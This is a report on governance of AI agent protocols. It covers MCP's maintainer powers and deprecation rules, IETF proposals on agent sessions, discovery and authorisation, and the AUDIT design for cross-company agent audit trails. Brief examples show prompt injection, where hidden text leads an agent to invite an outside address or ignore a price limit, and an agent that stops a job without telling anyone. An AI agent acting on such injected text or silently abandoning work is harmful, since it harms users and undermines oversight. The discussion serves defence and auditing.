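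The trouble this caused varied by product. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) presented it as a forced rebuild for advertising companies. MCP Playground (2026), looking back after four months, called the code changes small and said the SDK handled most of them. The failure users encountered was that servers supporting only the new version refused old clients, so MCP Playground advised operators of public servers to keep the old method enabled. The official Ruby SDK lets one server handle both kinds of client.

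### Who decides

Until mid-2025, MCP had no formal rules for making decisions. Its July 2025 governance announcement introduced Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), modelled on those used by Python and Rust (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anyone can write a SEP, but a working group or the core maintainers must sponsor it before formal review. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote. A SEP that changes the protocol cannot become final until the project's conformance tests cover it.

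The table combines the Model Context Protocol's governance rules with the employers named in the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainer update, the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), and the Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*.

| Role | Powers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Run one area, such as an SDK or a working group | A longer public list |
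| Core maintainers | Vote on SEPs, overrule maintainers by majority, appoint and remove maintainers | Caitie McCaffrey (Microsoft), Nick Cooper (OpenAI), Clare Liguori (Amazon Web Services), Kurtis Van Gent (Google Cloud), Peter Alexander, Paul Carleton |
| Lead maintainers | Veto any decision, appoint and remove core maintainers | David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky (both Anthropic) |

According to the Model Context Protocol's description of these roles, lead maintainers serve for life and can act alone. They are expected to explain their reasons publicly, but the rules do not limit what they can veto. An IETF participant who loses an argument can appeal to committees outside the working group, whereas in MCP the lead maintainers make the final decision. Each lead maintainer has more formal power than any one browser maker has in the WHATWG, where it takes three of the four companies to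 win a vote.

Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve it. Three votes against an amendment block it, whether or not the two lead maintainers count towards the total. The core maintainers from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Google could therefore block an amendment that gave Anthropic's employees more power, but they could not propose one that reduced it.

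Positions belong to individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. A company therefore cannot buy a place, but the rules do not limit how many places its employees can hold. Delimarsky worked at Microsoft before he joined Anthropic. When he became a lead maintainer in April 2026, Anthropic's employees held both vetoes.

### What the foundation's members control

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on 9 December 2025 (Tiwari, 2026, *MCP 2026 Roadmap*). Companies pay to join the foundation, but membership does not give them a vote on a SEP. The foundation's governing board decides how to spend the fees, which members to recruit and which projects to accept, while MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the specification.

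The move did add an outside check, because LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company, must approve any change to MCP's governance rules. The specification also has an open licence, so a group dissatisfied with the maintainers could copy the text and develop its own version. It would then have to persuade the makers of the main agents to adopt that version.

A company that wants influence over the Model Context Protocol does better to employ someone who works on it. In its August 2026 roadmap post, the project warned that maintainers have little time for reviews and would spend it first on five priority areas. Proposals outside those areas wait longer. The core maintainers set these priorities, so they can delay a proposal for months without rejecting it.

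### The deprecation policy

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted its rules for retiring features through a proposal called SEP-2596. The proposal says the rules were meant to end confusion, because maintainers had called one feature "deprecated" and another "soft-deprecated" without saying what either word meant or when the feature would be removed. At a meeting in New York on 31 March 2026, large implementers described supporting old versions indefinitely as "corrosive tech debt". The core maintainers agreed the next day that MCP needed a deprecation cycle, and the proposal dates from 17 April. It cites the IETF's ban on TLS 1.0 and 1.1 as a precedent.

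Every feature of the core specification is now Active, Deprecated or Removed. An Active feature is a normal part of the current version. A Deprecated feature still works, but new products should not use it and existing ones should move away from it. A Removed feature is gone from the next version, though SDKs may keep supporting it for people who use an older version.

Deprecating a feature requires a SEP that states the reason, what developers should use instead, and a notice period of at least twelve months. Any replacement must already be part of the specification when the notice period begins. That period starts on the day of the release that marks the feature as deprecated, so all features deprecated in one release have the same earliest removal date.

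SEP-2596 accepts three reasons for deprecating a feature: another feature has replaced it, it poses a risk that cannot be fixed in place, or hardly anyone uses it. The Model Context Protocol's separate policy page also allows any other reason the core maintainers consider appropriate, so the list does not restrict them much.

Removal then needs no second SEP. While preparing a release, the core maintainers check that the replacement still exists and decide whether to remove the feature or keep it for longer. But the project's announcement in May said that removal would take a separate SEP, and the MCP PHP SDK's *Deprecation policy* says the same. Developers who rely on either will expect another chance to object before the feature is removed.

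Most deprecation warnings appear in SDKs. In their next release after a feature is deprecated, top-tier SDKs must mark it as deprecated using their programming language's standard method, and include the earliest removal date where possible. They should also show a warning whenever a program uses the feature. An SDK that persistently fails to do this can lose its top-tier status.

The Model Context Protocol's public registry lists each deprecated feature, its replacement and the earliest it can be removed. In late November 2026, the registry showed that the maintainers had not removed anything under the policy.

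| Feature | What it does | Replacement | Notice ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | Tells the server which folders it may work in | Name the folders in the tool call or the server's settings | 28 July 2027 |
| Sampling | Lets the server ask the client's model to write something | The server's owner connects to a model directly | 28 July 2027 |
| Logging | Sends the server's log messages to the client | Standard error output, or the OpenTelemetry standard | 28 July 2027 |
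| Dynamic Client Registration | Registers a client with each authorisation server | A client description at a web address | 28 July 2027 |
| HTTP+SSE | The original way to reach a remote server | Streamable HTTP | Three months after SEP-2596 became final |

Two entries don't fit the policy well. For Dynamic Client Registration, the registry cites an ordinary change request instead of a SEP. For HTTP+SSE, the July release announcement promised a year to move away, but the registry gives three months because the maintainers had first called it deprecated in March 2025. The first scheduled release in which they could remove it is March 2027 under the registry's rule and September 2027 under the announcement's.

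### Working out the dates

Suppose the maintainers deprecated a feature on 28 July 2026. Twelve months' notice ends on 28 July 2027.

The policy allows a shorter period for an active security risk. A risk qualifies if someone has published a security advisory or attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and if no fix exists that would leave the feature in place. The core maintainers must approve the shorter period, which must last at least ninety days. Counting from 28 July 2026, the ninetieth day is 26 October 2026.

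The maintainers can remove the feature only in a new version, so it would not disappear on either date. The Model Context Protocol's release schedule, announced in November 2026, is two versions a year.

| Route | Notice ends | Next scheduled version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28 July 2027 | 28 September 2027 |
| Security risk | 26 October 2026 | 30 March 2027 |

The maintainers moved the next version from December 2026 to March, so the ninety-day route takes about eight months unless they publish a version outside the schedule.

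A flaw in a feature that is still Active could last longer. If someone published one on 1 October 2026, the feature would not become Deprecated until the March 2027 version. The ninety days would end on 28 June, and the next scheduled version is due on 28 September, almost a year after the flaw became public. The maintainers could shorten this by issuing a special version, but the policy does not require it.

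An operator can switch off a dangerous feature before the specification changes, as browser makers did with SSL 3.0 within three months of the POODLE attack. But if the calendar company did this, it would risk breaking agents that still used the feature. Until the specification changed, another company could also leave the feature on and still comply.

### What the policy leaves open

SEP-2596 lists the lack of shared usage data as one of its gaps. The maintainers can retire a feature because hardly anyone uses it, but they have to rely on the SDK maintainers to tell them how much it is used. In 2018, by contrast, browser makers could each publish figures for how little of their traffic still used TLS 1.0.

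Protocol messages don't indicate when a feature is deprecated. If the calendar company wrote its own server without an official SDK and nobody there reads the changelog, it may not learn that a feature was removed until something stops working. The SEP suggests adding a field to each response to announce the deprecation, but leaves that for a later proposal because it would change the protocol and not just the process.

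The SEP also did not settle how long SDKs must support old versions of the specification. Suppose the calendar company updates its SDK once every two years, and each SDK release supports only the newest version. The company could skip from a release that predates a deprecation to one that follows the removal, and never see the warning. The SEP proposes that SDKs support every version from at least the past twelve months, but that would still not help the company unless it also installed the releases in between.

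### The servers already running

Without usage data, the project cannot easily tell how many servers are out of date. *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* (Lane, 2026) gives a rough indication from the project's public directory, where 59.5% of the 20,359 servers listed in August 2026 had only one published release. The share that was out of date is probably lower, because some of these servers must have been new and an owner can update a server without publishing it again.

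Lane also found that only about 1.5% of servers had used the directory's deprecation label. In 369 code repositories for companies' own servers, just one README file mentioned an end date. Almost 97% of version numbers followed the project's recommended format, so owners were not ignoring its advice in general, but the project had not told them how to retire a tool.

Lane's main criticism is that SEP-2596 covers the protocol but not the tools that agents use through it. Suppose the calendar company changes the description of `create_event` from "Creates an event" to "Creates an event and emails every guest". The fields stay the same, so automatic checks for breaking changes don't detect the change. But the model reads the description when it chooses a tool, so agents may start avoiding this one for private reminders. Lane had catalogued 61,097 tools, of which 58,937 had prose descriptions.

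Some developers argue that notice of changes matters less for agents because a model can adapt. Lane accepts this for small changes, such as renaming a field from `qty` to `quantity`. A new price or a withdrawn permission is harder to adapt to, since a person would complain to the supplier, while an agent may retry and then stop doing the job without telling anyone. Cloudflare now lets administrators rewrite the descriptions of tools on servers they do not own. This helps the company that makes the edits, but two companies using the same tool may then give their agents different descriptions of it.

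Authentication has also lagged behind the specification. In their November roadmap, the maintainers wrote that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP's authorisation rules are designed for a person approving access in a browser, so they do not suit an agent running overnight on a company's servers. The maintainers plan a standard way for such an agent to identify itself, but for now anyone who steals a pasted key can use it until someone cancels it.

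### Agent2Agent's break at version 1.0

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced for agents to pass work to one another, had a similar break in 2026. Suppose the manager's agent asks the supplier's agent whether Thursday at three is free. Under version 0.3, the text of the question looked like this:

```
{"kind": "text", "text": "Is Thursday at three free?"}
```

Version 1.0 dropped the `kind` label, and the name of the remaining field shows what it contains:

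```
{"text": "Is Thursday at three free?"}
```

It also renamed the methods and the states of a task, so `working` became `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. An old program that looks for a `kind` label or the word `working` will find neither. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* describes how the SDKs handle this with a compatibility mode for version 0.3. The JavaScript SDK reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was settled, and the guide tells developers to plan around that delay.

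MCP did better on this point. Its TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs all supported the July version on the day it came out, because top-tier SDKs must do so and their maintainers had the ten-week trial to prepare. A2A's version numbers gave a clearer warning of breaking changes. Developers generally expect an early version such as 0.3 to change and 1.0 to be stable, but the date 2026-07-28 does not show that this version of MCP breaks compatibility with 2025-11-25. The MCP project intends to keep using dates.

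### Speed under a small group

MCP has drawn opposing complaints about how it handles change. Jaiswal (2026) wrote in *MCP 2026-07-28* that before the policy "Breaking changes could arrive without warning", which is a problem for anyone with a working server and little time to maintain it. The large implementers in New York objected to having to support old versions for too long. The policy of twelve months' notice followed by optional removal gives each side part of what it wanted.

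The best argument for quick revision is that mistakes are easier to fix early, as with batching. The maintainers took longer to remove sessions. The SEP that made MCP stateless was created on 18 June 2025, according to the protocol's index, and the change took effect 13 months later. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million SDK downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. If the maintainers had removed sessions in 2025, far fewer products would have needed to change.

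This redesign was slow even though few people made the decisions, and having so few may have added to the delay. The Model Context Protocol's roadmap post of March 2026 described an earlier time when most work "flowed through a handful of people", and review time is still scarce. But some of the delay was useful, because the redesign depended on several other proposals, including one for a new way for servers to question users, which the project opened only in February 2026.

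The benefits were also uneven. Companies that run many copies of a server no longer have to manage sessions, while someone with a single server on one machine had to do the same migration and gained less from it. The release announcement quotes Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare in favour, but the first three employ core maintainers, so their praise is not independent. Supabase, a smaller company that hosts databases, also benefited. It said that it could not easily ask users for confirmation under the old design and now plans to do so before running a query that would delete data.

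noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* points out that, once Sampling is removed, server developers who relied on the client's model will have to pay for one themselves. That could favour companies that already have a contract with a model provider. Anthropic sells access to models, so it has a conflict of interest, but this is weak evidence of capture because the maintainers published their reasons and anyone could comment on the SEP. A veto that protected an Anthropic product against the wishes of most core maintainers would be much stronger evidence.

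Removing sessions was probably worth the disruption, because the change would have been more disruptive with each month of delay. That growing disruption also makes another break of that size harder to justify. The maintainers seem to accept this, and under the new schedule a proposal that is not ready moves to the next version instead of delaying the release. They have not yet shown that they will remove a feature that people use. The first may be HTTP+SSE, on 30 March 2027, two years after they told developers to stop using it.

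## The 2026 debate over which body should hold agent protocols

On 23 July 2026, five days before MCP dropped sessions, a group of engineers asked the IETF to start work on a new session layer for agents. Their proposal, agentproto (Agent Communication Protocols), had a two-hour slot at the IETF's meeting in Vienna. The Linux Foundation already hosted MCP and A2A, so the engineers had to explain what the IETF could add.

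### Who asked for the work

The idea went back to a side meeting in Montreal in November 2025. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the designers of the internet telephony protocol SIP, helped run it. The draft charter that Raggett (2026) sent to a W3C mailing list in January included a protocol for agents to work with one another, probably based on A2A. By July the proponents instead wanted to build a lower layer that both MCP and A2A could run on.

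*Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) listed nine proponents. Three worked for Huawei (Lionel Morand, Arashmid Akhavain and Hesham Moussa), two for Cisco (Suresh Krishnan and Cullen Jennings), and one each for Alibaba (Dapeng Liu), Nokia (Zaheduzzaman Sarker) and China Mobile (Kehan Yao). The ninth, Rosenberg, listed a personal address. The employers named did not include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Amazon, whose employees help run MCP.

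Most of these companies sell network equipment or run networks, and they have long experience with the IETF. An Alibaba engineer told the session that the company is also deploying MCP, but the MCP project has not named any Alibaba employee as a core maintainer. Moving part of the work to the IETF would give all of these companies more influence over that work. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but the technical problem is still real.

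The presenters illustrated the problem with a business trip. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and the agent passes the work to an airline's agent and a hotel chain's agent. Partway through, the traveller says, "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the hotel chain's agent, and any other agent it has called on, without disturbing the flight. It should also arrive without waiting for any large file the agents are exchanging.

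The presenters argued that HTTP cannot manage this because it treats each request separately. WebSocket, which keeps a connection open, cannot give one message priority or close only part of an exchange. They proposed a session protocol on top of newer transports based on QUIC. A second document, the framework, would describe how to combine the protocol with other groups' work on identity, authorisation and discovery.

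### Eight shows of hands

The results come from the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). Orie Steele, one of the two chairs, compiled the minutes with an AI agent from human notes, the chat and the slides. The employers listed for the speakers still needed checking.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
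| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The IETF attendance list has 368 names, so many people did not answer. The chairs still had to confirm consensus on the mailing list.

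The 154 to 51 result is hard to interpret because the question was about a working group "with this charter", and most people had just rejected the charter's scope. If the same 210 or so people answered both questions, at least 68 wanted the group despite thinking its scope was wrong. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, who presented some of the use cases, warned against treating "correct" as if it meant "complete". Some speakers wanted the group to do much less, while Altanai Bisht wanted it to add signals that would help applications detect misuse, and Pamela Dingle asked about revoking a session once an agent is no longer available.

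Forty-two people offered to implement the protocols, and more than three times as many offered to write or review drafts. The comparison is rough because the chairs added the implementation question during the session and only 110 people answered it. Many people also do useful work at the IETF without building products. But XHTML 2 failed because no major browser maker would build it, and it is unclear from the show of hands whether any of the 42 make a widely used agent.

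### Standardise now, or wait for something that works

Those who wanted to act quickly argued that agent software was already splitting into incompatible groups. Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of frameworks for building agents, each with its own transport and joined to the others by custom code. Connecting ten frameworks directly to one another takes 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 links. With a shared protocol, it takes only ten, one for each framework.

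Grace Rachmany suggested that this "fragmentation" might just be early experimentation, and asked how quickly the IETF could change direction if it chose the wrong framework. MCP's quick reversals on batching and long-running tasks partly support her view. An IETF working group can revise an unpublished draft just as freely, but changing a published standard requires going through the approval process again.

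Stephen Farrell, who had opposed the banks over TLS 1.3, wanted the group to wait. When one agent passes a task to another, information about who has authorised what has to go with it, and he knew of no proof of concept showing that this could be done safely. He suggested letting others produce one and then deciding which gaps the IETF should fill. Jennings agreed that some uses might not yet be possible with reasonable security, but he thought the IETF's strictness about security was a reason to do the work there.

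Farrell's order is safer for a standard. The TLS 1.3 trials exposed faults that nobody had found by reading the drafts, and agentproto had no comparable results. But Jennings was right that security specialists should be involved early. MCP was late to adopt the IETF's check against mix-up attacks, and companies will keep connecting agents while the specialists wait for a demonstration.

Several people thought a much smaller project could succeed. Brian Trammell asked for the fewest parts needed to support what was new about agents, which he saw as the way their connections keep changing. An identifier that travels with a task, and a few rules for passing it on, might be worth standardising. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has such an identifier, and Trammell suggested that the IETF could define what it means so that other protocols could use it.

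The office manager's agent could give the supplier's meeting an identifier and attach it to both the question for the supplier's agent and the calendar entry. If the supplier cancels, each company can find everything connected with that meeting and leave the week's other appointments alone. The companies don't have to agree on how an agent stores its notes or how its model reasons.

Opinions on the framework were split. Eliot Lear worried that nobody would use it, and Trammell would have kept it only as a reference for terms. Ted Hardie wanted to write the framework first and to describe the work as passing context between parties, so that MCP and A2A developers would not see it as a replacement for their protocols. Rosenberg liked that description. Trammell's version seems the most likely to ship, because implementers can add an identifier to existing products, whereas a framework is useful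 only once it correctly accounts for many other groups' work.

### Sessions after MCP had removed them

Maxwell Gerber asked in the session's chat how a new session layer would work with MCP, which was about to become stateless. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the developers of MCP and A2A would rebuild those protocols on an IETF protocol when both already handled sessions and context at scale.

"Session" had two meanings in the debate. An MCP session tied a client to information stored on one server, whereas a session in agentproto would link several parties to a task and survive pauses or a change of device. Thomas McCarthy-Howe therefore thought MCP's change did not matter, and Rosenberg took MCP's difficulties as evidence that developers needed a better design. He argued that a new protocol could offer sessions and still spread work across many servers.

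This is a better answer to Gerber than to Pallagatti. MCP's maintainers had just asked developers to migrate away from sessions. A calendar company with a single server would gain little from another migration, while a company that handles live voice and video might gain a lot. Live media is therefore a better place to start than ordinary tool calls, by RFC 5218's reasoning about costs and benefits. Richard Barnes also doubted that a protocol should do this at all, noting that familiar protocols such as HTTP and SSH have no way to pause and resume.

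In slides published by the IETF, the chairs acknowledged that the group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but "cannot direct" them. Dapeng Liu reported that someone from MCP had submitted a change to the draft charter, a sign of some goodwill on that side.

At the end of the session, the area director, Charles Eckel, promised a new mailing list, and the chairs took the scope back for revision. On 27 August, A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The two protocols that agentproto hoped to support now shared an organisation where differences between them could be settled. Agentproto was still active that autumn. The IETF agenda for a November session on auditing agents listed it as related work, but this does not mean the IETF had chartered it.

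### How agent discovery got its charter

A second proposal, DAWN, dealt with discovery, which is how a client finds an agent and learns which protocol it uses. Its session in Vienna went worse, but it moved faster afterwards. Participants disagreed about almost everything, including whether the thing to discover was an agent, a tool or any "entity" (IETF, 2026).

Eric Rescorla, who edited the TLS 1.3 standard, complained that DAWN would solve an easy problem with "no plan to solve anything difficult". The easy problem was looking up an agent whose organisation the client already knows, which resembles an ordinary DNS query. The difficult one was searching the whole internet for an agent that can do a particular task, such as translating French into English. Rosenberg called internet-wide discovery unsolvable and wanted to exclude it. Benjamin Schwartz pointed out that office computers already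 use a DNS-based method to find a nearby printer.

Hardie suggested looking for proprietary methods already in use and making them work together. At the end, Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, was unsure whether a charter would follow.

The IESG approved the charter after its scope was narrowed. It put the draft in its *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) out for comment until 31 August, and by 22 October it had approved the version in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). Clients will be able to look for agents on a local network, inside an organisation, or at another organisation they have a trust relationship with. An office manager's agent could therefore ask a supplier's domain which agents it offers, but it couldn't search all suppliers for one with a free slot on Thursday, because the charter excludes searching and ranking.

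The approved charter also requires DAWN to protect the integrity of the information it carries, which stops someone on the network from substituting a different agent's address. The charter leaves out methods for judging whether an agent is trustworthy, so a correctly delivered address could still lead to a malicious agent. In July, when internet-wide discovery was still under discussion, Muhammad Usama Sardar had objected to leaving trust out. The narrower scope addresses part of his objection, since the parties are supposed to trust each other already.

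Under the August plan, the working group would send its protocol to the IESG in December 2027. Two new versions of MCP are scheduled before then, so its developers may well settle on their own discovery method before DAWN finishes.

### Two proposals called AAuth

The overlap was greater in authorisation. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independently developed proposals, both named AAuth. Dick Hardt's has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for signing in to websites. The other, by Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth, which MCP already uses. WIMSE, an IETF working group on identity for software, is developing a third document, the AI Identity Management System.

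The two AAuths start from different problems. Rosenberg and White began with people who talk to an agent by phone or text message and so can't complete a browser login mid-conversation. Hardt uses a "mission", a goal shared by many separate interactions. The manager's instruction to book the morning's meetings would be a mission, and the agent might work on it with several companies over several hours.

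In Vienna, Hardie warned against confusing a token that links a request to a mission with one that authorises an action. If a prompt injection in the supplier's hidden text led the agent to invite the outside address, the request could look like part of its mission to book meetings, even though the manager never approved it. A calendar company that accepted the mission token as permission would send the invitation.

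Duplication may eventually force the calendar company to support both designs, or to choose one and lose customers whose agents use the other. But neither proposal is a standard yet, and letting them compete at this stage is an easy way to find out whether OAuth can be extended far enough. Kathleen Moriarty told the session that OAuth had turned out not to fit, while Krishnan still expected the OAuth group to handle authorisation.

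Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C than expected. For example, one IETF working group lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, and another lets websites check the identity of automated visitors. The worst overlaps seem to occur earlier, among drafts that no group has adopted. Counting those drafts is misleading. Of the twelve related drafts listed on the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page in July, two had the same title and apparently described the same way of carrying MCP over a media transport.

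### The W3C's groups and NIST's initiative

At the W3C, most of this work has happened in community groups, including the AI Agent Protocol Community Group. Gaowei Chang, founder of the open-source Agent Network Protocol, posted summaries of the group's meetings to its mailing list in late 2025. A new community group needs only five supporters, and the W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by thread* (2025) shows someone on the same list looking for one more to start another group, on "Agent Semantic Communication".

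WebMCP, which lets a web page offer its functions as tools to an agent in the browser, has stronger backing. The calendar company could offer `create_event` by adding a few lines of script to its existing page, using the manager's existing login and without running an MCP server. Editors from Microsoft and Google worked on the February 2026 draft, and Google released an early preview in Chrome that month. The draft came from the Web Machine Learning Community Group and was not on the W3C's standards track. As with earlier web features, a browser maker's decision to ship WebMCP will probably matter more than the draft's formal status.

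The US government has left the choice of body to industry. In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encourages open-source protocols that their communities maintain, and funds or conducts research on agent security and identity. Its early work was mainly consultation, including a request for information on securing agents and a concept paper on identifying them and authorising their actions.

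NIST could still have a large effect on the outcome. If it recommends one way of identifying agents and federal agencies start asking for it, suppliers will have a reason to adopt it, whichever body wrote the specification. Some suppliers had the same kind of reason to adopt standalone ML-KEM.

### What each venue offers

None of these bodies is best on every point. The table compares their terms, using their own rules and the pace of earlier work.

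| Venue | Pace | Patents | Who can take part and decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, in the Agentic AI Foundation | Five versions in under 21 months | Contributors license patents covering what they contribute | Anyone can propose a change; maintainers decide, and either of two people can veto it |
| IETF working group | DAWN plans about 14 months from charter to finished draft | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know about, but owners may charge | Anyone can take part without a fee; the chairs judge consensus, and others can appeal |
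| W3C working group | Four years for CSP Level 2 | Participants must license essential patents free of charge | Organisations pay to join; anyone can file a Formal Objection |
| W3C community group | Can start with five people | Contributors license patents covering what they contribute | Anyone can join, but its reports are not standards |

The minutes from Vienna record no discussion of the patent terms, which deserve more attention. Nokia and Huawei earn money by licensing patents on mobile phone standards. Neither has shown any sign of planning to charge for agentproto, but IETF rules would not prevent it. A small agent maker would be safer with the W3C's terms. The foundation's protection is narrower than the W3C's because it doesn't cover patents owned by companies that have contributed nothing.

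The IETF has the best record of the three on security review. Its working groups include people whose job is to find flaws in protocols. The MCP project can react faster but relies on a few busy maintainers to notice a problem. The IETF's advantage is smaller when the problem is how a model interprets text, since its reviewers know far more about cryptography and networks than about models.

It makes sense for MCP to keep the format of tool calls, since developers are still learning what they need and can benefit from quick changes. The IETF is better suited to discovery, credentials and task identifiers, which several protocols have to share and which will be hard to replace later. Browser features belong at the W3C, preferably in a working group once two browser makers have tried them. MCP's maintainers could hand any part of it that becomes stable enough to the IETF, but they would have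 to give up their veto over that part.

If the work is divided this way, the calendar company would have to follow several bodies, and there may be problems that none of them takes responsibility for. In Vienna, Naveed Ihsanullah gave the example of an investigator who may need to know who was responsible for an agent months after its credentials expired and its session ended. Agentproto's proponents expected the OAuth and WIMSE groups to deal with identity. Ihsanullah objected that those groups work on credentials for running software, which do not establish a lasting owner. DAWN's charter excludes managing agents' identities.

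## Shared records for monitoring agents

Ihsanullah's investigator would have to piece together an incident from several companies' records. When an agent hands work to another company's agent, a reviewer needs to know who asked for the work, what they authorised, what each agent did and how those steps connect. Most companies' logs cover only what their own software did.

An IETF proposal called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) would link records across companies. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor software, is working on common names for the details in such records.

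### A ticket that three logs cannot explain

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe a user who asks their agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Suppose the user had set a limit of 400 dollars, and the three companies' logs contain these entries:

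| Company | Its own log |
|---|---|
| Maker of the traveller's agent | 10:00:02, asked agency for a flight to Perth; 10:00:09, received ticket |
| Booking agency | 10:00:04, received request 7731; 10:00:06, ordered ticket from airline |
| Airline | 10:00:07, sold business-class ticket, order K52, to agency |

Every entry is true, but together they do not show who made the mistake. The traveller's agent may have left the limit out of its request, the agency's agent may have dropped it, or the airline's agent may have ignored it. The entries are also hard to match, because the agency calls the job 7731 and the airline calls it K52. Matching them by time works only if the companies' clocks agree and the agency was not ordering several tickets in the same second.

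Now suppose each company records the terms it received or passed on, and they all attach the same identifier to the job:

| Record | Made by | Follows | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Traveller's app | – | Traveller asks for a cheap flight, up to 400 dollars |
| R2 | Traveller's agent | R1 | Agency may buy an economy ticket for up to 400 dollars |
| R3 | Agency's agent | R2 | Orders the first available seat, with no price limit |
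| R4 | Airline | R3 | Receives that order and issues a business-class ticket for 2,900 dollars |

The fault lies between R2 and R3, where the agency's agent ordered more than it was allowed to buy. R4 is valuable because it contains the order as the airline received it. If the agency later rewrote R3 to include the limit, R3 would no longer match R4.

These records do not show why the agent dropped the limit. The agency's programmers may have made a mistake, or the agent may have read a fare listing with a hidden instruction to ignore prices. To find out, the investigator would also need a record of what the agent read before it placed the order.

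The records also come too late to stop the purchase. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, explains why the airline could not easily have refused it. Each step in a delegation chain should only be able to narrow the authority it passes on. But existing tokens typically carry a fixed set of permissions, and often only the company that issued the token enforces the narrowing. The airline cannot tell from such a token what the traveller allowed two steps earlier.

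### How AUDIT would link the steps

Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT base their proposal on a distinction between logging and auditing. A log shows a company what its own software did, such as making a payment. An audit has to connect the payment to what the user wanted and to the permission in force at the time, and convince someone who does not trust the agent or its operator.

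Each party therefore records its own part, and outside services record requests as they arrive, whatever the agent reports. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record:

| Type | What it captures | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals | The traveller's request |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and with what limits | The agency may spend up to 400 dollars |
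| Action | A call to an outside tool or service | The order to the airline |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The traveller raises the limit to 600 dollars |

Using the draft's placeholder field names, R3 could look like this:

```
{"event_id": "R3",
 "trace_id": "trip-81c",
 "parent_id": "R2",
 "timestamp": "2026-12-04T10:00:06Z",
 "type": "action",
 "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "agency-agent"},
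 "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "traveller-5"},
 "action": {"type": "api_call",
            "target": "airline.example",
            "operation": "order_ticket"},
 "delegation_chain": ["traveller-5", "personal-agent", "agency-agent"],
 "authorization": {"scope": ["flight.buy"]}}
```

The `trace_id` is the same in all four records, and the `parent_id` points to the previous step. The agents have to pass both along with the work, in HTTP headers or inside the access token. The W3C's Trace Context standard already defines a header with trace and parent identifiers, but Kühlewind and Birkholz propose adding who is acting, for whom and with what permission.

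The order of the records matters as much as their contents. In the draft's samples, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but the user doesn't approve writing to the calendar until 10:02. This is presumably unintentional, but an auditor would look for this kind of mismatch.

Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal in May, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. Many such chains probably exist, since MCP's maintainers say existing servers rely on pasted keys. A key shared by an office identifies the office but not the manager who gave the instruction.

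### Attestation and transparency logs

Signed records can still be false, so the draft adds two optional checks. The first, attestation, ties a record to the software that produced it. In the strongest form, hardware in the agency's server signs a fingerprint of the program and its settings, and an independent verifier compares it with the fingerprint of an approved version. This could show that the agency was running the version of its agent that enforces price limits, but not that the model had interpreted the request correctly.

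A transparency log makes it hard to change or deny a record later. It is a list that anyone with access can check and that its operator can only add to. Such logs commonly arrange fingerprints of their entries in a tree. With four records, whose fingerprints are h₁ to h₄, and a hash function H:

a = H(h₁, h₂)
b = H(h₃, h₄)
root = H(a, b)

The operator signs the root. A receipt for R3 contains h₄ and a, so anyone who holds R3 can calculate h₃, then b, then the root, and compare the result with the signed root. If the agency later adds a price limit to R3, h₃ changes and the calculated root no longer matches the signed one. Each level of the tree halves the number of fingerprints, so a receipt from a log with a million entries needs only about 20 fingerprints.

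A dishonest operator could show different roots to different people, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that companies needing strong protection register records in several logs and check that they are consistent. The agency could also register a false record, or wait for a complaint before deciding what to register. The draft asks companies to register a record before it leaves their systems, or as soon as the network allows, so an auditor should treat a late receipt as weaker evidence.

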